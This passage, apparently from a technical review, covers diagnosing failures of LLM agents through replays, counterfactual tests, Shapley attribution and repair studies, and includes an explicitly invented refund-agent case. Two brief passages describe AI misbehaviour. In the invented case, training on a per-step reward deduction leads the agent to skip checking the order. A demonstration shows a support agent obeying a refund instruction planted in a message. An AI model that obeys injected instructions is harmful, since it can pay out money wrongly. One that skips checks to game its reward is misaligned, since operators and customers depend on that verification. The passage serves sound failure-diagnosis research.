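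They prove a limit on what more reading can achieve. Suppose a tool call failed because of either a timeout or wrong arguments, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β measure how similar the evidence would look under the two causes, from 0 if it identifies the cause to 1 if it would look the same under both. Any rule for choosing the repair from this evidence will be wrong with a probability of at least

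λ(1 − λ)β²

If the causes are equally likely and β = 0.8, that is 0.25 × 0.64 = 16%. Asking a better model to read the same record again cannot lower this limit. A replay can, if its result would differ between the two causes. With n executed checks whose results have similarities ρ₁ to ρₙ under the two causes, the best rule's chance of error is at most

½ × β × ρ₁ × … × ρₙ

Two checks with a similarity of 0.5 each bring this to 10%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular model will use the results well.

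### Hidden differences between the original and the replay

A saved copy of the files and database may omit something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored 24 saved states and compared each continuation with the live run. The snapshots were identical by every check, but the continuations differed in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%.

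The saved state was missing the position in the sequence of random numbers. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the restored run started it again, so different tool calls failed. In all 24 states, the five copies of each restored run agreed with one another because they started from the same wrong position, so comparing only the copies would have wrongly suggested a perfect replay. Saving and restoring the position made all 24 continuations match the live run.

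The final grade was the same in every case because the program kept retrying failed calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether a language model would have reacted differently to the changed failures. The omission doesn't necessarily bias a comparison between a correction and a placebo if both start from the same restored state and draw their random events in the same way. But it weakens the claim that the result applies to the original run.

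Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on which outputs are compared. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failures in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They required the printed output, database changes and test results to match the original run. With the original random seed, 42 replays passed. Resetting the seed before every interaction raised the number to 68. Most of the difference came from login tokens in the printed output. When Liu and Lu ignored that output, 66 replays passed without the resets and 70 passed with them.

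A replay can pass every check and still behave differently later. In one case, two replay methods both passed, but one had produced 20 different login tokens and the other had produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then added a program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. This worked when the tokens were different but failed when they were the same, because logging out had cancelled the only token. An agent continuing from these two states could meet different obstacles, although the records gave no basis for preferring either replay.

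### Hosted models, irreversible actions and cost

Running a model on a company's servers adds a source of variation that outside researchers usually can't control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one such model with the same text and random seed, at temperature 1.0, and the outputs differed in all four comparable pairs of calls. On servers they controlled, the outputs matched in all 34 calls.

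Developers can avoid part of this problem by replaying recorded outputs up to the chosen step. Luan and colleagues' software does this for both the model and its tools, and stops if a request differs from the recording. It reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. The remaining variation arose mostly after the chosen step, where the model and tools ran live. In one case, Wikipedia had answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests. A single continuation from a hosted model is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have to compare success rates over several.

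Replaying recorded results also doesn't restore the state of outside systems. If the agent created a refund before the chosen step, the recording can supply the tool's old response without putting the refund back in the database. Any live step that reads the order will then find something different from what it found in the original run. Luan and colleagues require outside systems to be reset, isolated or restored before the run continues.

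Some actions cannot be undone or safely repeated. A shop cannot recall an e-mail that the customer has read, and a replay on the live system could pay a second refund. Shah leaves real tools with such effects out of scope, and ReplayRCA uses a simulation. To test a failure from live service, the shop would need a copy of its database as it stood at the chosen step, a payment service that moves no money, and a simulated customer. The result would depend partly on how closely the simulated customer behaves like the real one.

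Adding the ability to save and restore runs also takes work. Ma and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of code and a few days of an engineer's time to add it to one framework. That system solved mathematics problems and had no persistent external environment to save, so a web or coding agent would probably take more work.

Replays can take a lot of compute. The ReplayRCA study, including pilots and a separate experiment on supervising agents, used 6,258 continuations and 822 million input tokens, even though its agents were small models. Testing one step takes ten continuations, including those for the placebo, so testing all 66 steps of an average run would take 660. Developers will usually have to read the record first and replay only the few steps they suspect.

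## A worked diagnosis: which test separates which causes

To choose between possible causes, a developer needs a test whose expected result depends on which cause is present. In the table below, "repaired history" means correcting the agent's earlier errors in its context while leaving the database as it is. "Restored state" means undoing the damage in the database while leaving the context as it is. "Corrected call" means replacing one tool call and letting the agent continue. For these three tests, the table shows the predicted difference from a placebo replay.

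| Cause | Repeated runs | Repaired history | Restored state | Corrected call | Observation shown alone | Checkpoints or rewards compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Success falls with length; errors occur at scattered steps | Later steps go wrong as often as before | Later steps go wrong as often as before | Repairs one error; later steps go wrong as often as before | Same error rate as in context | No particular pattern |
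| Self-conditioning | Errors cluster after the first one | Fewer later errors | No change | Helps most at the first error | Fewer errors than in context | No particular pattern |
| Damaged state | Errors cluster after the first one | Little change | Fewer later errors | Helps if it prevents the damage | Same error rate as in context | No particular pattern |
| Faulty call | The same tool or argument often goes wrong | No change | No change | Run succeeds | Correct reading | No particular pattern |
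| Misreading | Errors follow the same kind of observation | Helps if it removes the false reading | No change | Run may succeed, but the false reading remains | Wrong if the observation is too hard; right if the context interferes | No particular pattern |
| Misspecified reward | The same habit appears in many tasks | Habit remains | Habit remains | Repairs the run, not the habit | Usually a correct reading | A corrected reward removes the habit |
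| Misassigned credit | The same habit appears in many tasks | Habit remains | Habit remains | Repairs the run, not the habit | Usually a correct reading | Dividing the same reward differently removes the habit |
| Fault in the task or grader | The same task always fails, or identical results get different verdicts | No change | No change | The right call still fails | Correct reading | Better agents fail the task too |

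None of these tests separates the following pairs:

| Pair | Reason | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty call, and a misreading that occurs only in the full context | The model reads the observation correctly when it sees it alone, and a corrected call can repair either | Asking about the fact in the full context, just before the call |
| Accumulation, and occasional faulty calls or misreadings | Accumulation consists of such errors, so both descriptions are true | Nothing, because the developer does not have to choose |
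| Wrong answer key, and an agent that always makes the same error | If the "corrected" call comes from the answer key, it succeeds in both cases | A person who works out the right result without the key |

Comparing checkpoints usually cannot separate the two training faults either. That takes retraining.

### An invented case: 100 refund tasks

The following case and all its numbers are invented. An online shop tests its refund agent on 100 tasks, running each one five times. The agent succeeds in 320 of the 500 runs, and its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

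| Task length | Tasks | Success | Tasks with a correct answer key | Success on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 40 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 40 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| About 20 steps | 30 | 90 of 150 (60%) | 25 | 90 of 125 (72%) |
| About 40 steps | 30 | 50 of 150 (33%) | 25 | 50 of 125 (40%) |

The developers check the grader first because this needs no new runs. They grade the saved databases again and get the same verdicts. Eighteen tasks failed all five times. An employee works out the correct refunds for these tasks by hand and finds that the answer key is wrong for ten of them, which account for 50 of the 180 failures.

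The decline remains after the developers remove these tasks. With a constant risk per step, 90% success on 10-step tasks would imply 0.9² = 81% on 20-step tasks and 0.9⁴ = 66% on 40-step tasks. The actual rates are 72% and 40%, so accumulation alone does not explain the decline, unless the longer tasks also contain harder steps.

**Reading the logs.** A simple program compares every refund in the 130 remaining failures with the complaint, the order and the policy. The agent paid a wrong refund in 84 runs and no refund in 30, and the other 16 failed in other ways. Most of the wrong refunds went to an order next to the right one in the customer's list, so the developers now suspect faulty tool calls.

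**Showing the observation alone.** This test takes one short request per attempt. For 40 of the wrong refunds, the developers give the model only the complaint and the order list and ask which order the complaint concerns. Over ten attempts per refund, it answers wrongly 6% of the time. When they ask the same question in the full context, just before the refund call, it answers wrongly 52% of the time. The agent has therefore often misidentified the order before it writes the call, so the diagnosis changes from a faulty call to a misreading that depends on the context.

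**Replaying the runs.** The developers restore 30 of the 84 runs at the wrong refund and continue each one five times under five conditions, for a total of 750 continuations:

| Change | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Refund call corrected | 57 of 150 (38%) |
| History repaired after the refund | 48 of 150 (32%) |
| Database restored after the refund | 36 of 150 (24%) |
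| History repaired and database restored | 93 of 150 (62%) |

Correcting the call helps, but the agent's earlier statement about the wrong order stays in the context, and in many continuations the agent pays a second refund on that order. Restoring only the database has the same problem, and its gain of 4 points could be chance. Repairing only the history leaves the wrong payment in place. Repairing both works far better, so the error spreads through both the context and the database.

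In this case the logs showed which step to replay. When they don't, the work grows with the number of steps the developers want to test. To choose steps with less work, Cha, Weon and Kang trained a small program to predict which events would have the largest effect if removed in a replay (*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, 2026). On unfamiliar kinds of run, its top five choices included 93% of the most influential events on average. Choosing at random found 45%, so the runs probably contained far fewer events than a typical agent's run.

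**Comparing checkpoints.** The developers run two earlier versions of the agent five times on each of the 90 sound tasks, for a total of 900 complete runs. The agent compared the order number with the complaint in 71% of runs before reinforcement learning, but the finished agent does so in only 22%. Its success rate rose to 76% halfway through training and then fell to 71%, while the training reward, which deducted points for every step, kept rising. When the developers rescore saved training runs without the deduction, runs that include the comparison move up the ranking. They now suspect that training on this reward led the agent to skip the comparison.

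**Retraining.** The developers do this last because it costs the most. They retrain the agent three times without the deduction, and three times with the original reward divided differently among the steps. Without the deduction, the agent makes the comparison in 65% of runs on average and succeeds in 82%. With only the division changed, the figures are 24% and 72%. The evidence now points to a misspecified reward that made the agent likely to misread the order list, after which the error spread through its context and the database. The 46 failures without a wrong refund still need a separate diagnosis.

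### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

In the replays, repairing both the history and the database raised success by 42 points, from 20% to 62%. Testing each repair alone does not account for the full gain, because repairing only the history adds 12 points and repairing only the database adds 4, for a total of 16, or 38% of the combined effect. The developers could instead measure how much success drops when they leave out one of the two repairs. Success drops by 38 points without the history repair and by 30 without the database repair, for a total of 68, or 162% of the combined effect.

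The gap is widest in two simple cases. If either of two errors is enough to make a run fail, correcting only one does not fix the run. If the run fails only when both errors occur, correcting either one fixes it, and both errors get full credit.

| | Each error is enough to cause failure | Only both errors together cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success after correcting neither | 0% | 0% |
| Success after correcting A only | 0% | 100% |
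| Success after correcting B only | 0% | 100% |
| Success after correcting both | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of the separate effects | 0% | 200% |
| Shapley value of each error | 50% | 50% |

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they calculate what share of a disease each risk factor causes. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that such shares usually add up to more than 100%, because lower blood pressure and lower cholesterol might each have prevented the same heart attack. Levine argues that a share means little unless someone names an intervention that would remove the risk. For an agent, that means stating exactly what the developers would change.

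In the replays, the two repairs can come in either order, and the Shapley value averages over both. Repairing the history adds 32 − 20 = 12 points if it comes first and 62 − 24 = 38 points if it comes second. Restoring the database adds 24 − 20 = 4 points if it comes first and 62 − 32 = 30 if it comes second. The values are

history: (12 + 38) / 2 = 25 points

database: (4 + 30) / 2 = 17 points

They add up to the full 42 points. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, use the same averaging for the risk factors of stroke and allow for one factor changing another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. An agent's errors can be linked in the same way. If the agent picks the right order at step 3, it will probably not pay the wrong refund at step 8, so the two errors are not independent.

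Two cases can have the same Shapley values but need different repairs. Both columns of the table above give each error 50%, but the developers have to correct both errors in one case and only one in the other. They should therefore keep the success rates for each combination as well as the final shares.

Shah's Causal Agent Replay software estimates Shapley values for the steps of a run. It keeps some of the original actions, has the agent choose the others again, and measures how often the run still fails. A run of n steps has 2ⁿ combinations, more than a million for 20 steps, so the software samples random orders of the steps and also uses each order in reverse. In a simulation with three steps, where failure required errors at two of them, the software gave the third step a value close to zero. The three values added up to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

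In a demonstration with simulated tools, a support agent read a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The software traced the failure to the step where the agent decided to obey, not to the later refund call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah does not report how often a replay repeats the original actions.

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) look for links between errors across many runs. They propose a link from error A to error B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. They test the link by editing A out of a run and checking whether B disappears. A language model given the resulting map of links usually became better at listing the kinds of error in a run. However, Hou and colleagues built the map from the same annotated runs they used for testing, which may have inflated the gain. They also kept every tool result unchanged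 when editing runs, so they would miss an error that spreads through a database.

### Remedies and evidence that they work

| Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Accumulation | Use fewer or more reliable steps, and catch errors before they do harm |
| Self-conditioning | Correct or remove known errors in the context |
| Damaged state | Restore a saved copy, and check the database after each change |
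| Faulty call | Check arguments against earlier observations before executing the call |
| Misreading | Make tool output clearer, or have the model read it in a separate short context |
| Misspecified reward | Correct the reward and retrain; until then, have the harness enforce the skipped step |
| Misassigned credit | Divide the same reward differently and retrain |
| Fault in the task or grader | Correct it and grade the saved runs again |

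For self-conditioning, removing selected parts of the context may work better than clearing all of it. Li and colleagues studied 237 conversations in which a model did worse than when it received the whole task in one message. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies at a time with the word "Acknowledged". In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score, but most replacements changed nothing. For misassigned credit, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proposes dividing the training reward among actions by their Shapley values.

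Two studies compare repairs guided by a diagnosis with plain reruns. Luan and colleagues found that three plain reruns repaired 6.9% of 536 failures. They also tested a method that looks for a suspicious step, returns to it and tells the agent what seems to be wrong. One attempt with this method repaired 20.1% of the failures, while returning to a random step without advice repaired 3.7%. They did not test the choice of step and the advice separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

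Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, worked with 123 tasks that an agent had failed on τ-bench. Each method had up to three further attempts:

| Method | Tasks repaired | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 43.1% | 1.38 million |
| Report of the failed outcome | 39.0% | 1.39 million |
| Agent's own reflection | 44.7% | 1.36 million |
| Diagnosis of the failed run | 60.2% | 1.15 million |
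| Diagnosis, with reminders during the new run | 69.1% | 1.20 million |

With the reminders, the method's advantage over plain reruns was largest on the banking tasks, where it repaired 59.0% and plain reruns repaired 26.5%. The advice drew partly on the benchmark's evaluation of the failed run, and a shop would not have such an evaluation for a live customer.

The reminders were useful because the agent often stopped following the advice. When it received the diagnosis only at the start, 71% of runs went five tool calls without violating the advice, and fewer than half went 13.

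Diagnosing the faulty step does not always repair more failures than rewriting the whole answer. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced suspected steps and reported repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failures. However, 354 of the 555 repairs came from three benchmarks on which a model only predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. They executed the repaired runs only on the fourth benchmark, programming, where the method repaired 41.2% of failures, compared with 80.3% when the model criticised and rewrote its whole answer.

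A repair also has to suit the agent that will carry it out. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested possible repairs for Qwen2.5-7B on the larger Qwen2.5-14B in simulated household tasks. The repairs selected this way raised the smaller model's success rate by 25 points less than those selected by testing on the smaller model itself. In one run, the larger model did not benefit from an early correction because it could already recover without it, while the smaller model depended on that correction most. Even a later version of the same agent, after one round of training on successful repairs, selected repairs that were 55 to 60 points worse for the original agent.

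Testing a repair before adopting it matters most when later repairs build on it. In *VERSE*, Wang and colleagues had a model revise a coding agent's harness over six rounds, along with the tools and notes the model used to make the revisions. The original harness solved 34.0% of new tasks. When the model could try its edits before submitting them, the final harness solved 41.1%. When it could not, the final harness solved 31.8%, and none of the revised harnesses beat the original on the validation tasks. Trying edits first made almost no difference when a model revised only the agent's harness (39.8% with trying, 39.2% without). Each figure comes from a single series of revisions, so chance may explain part of the differences.
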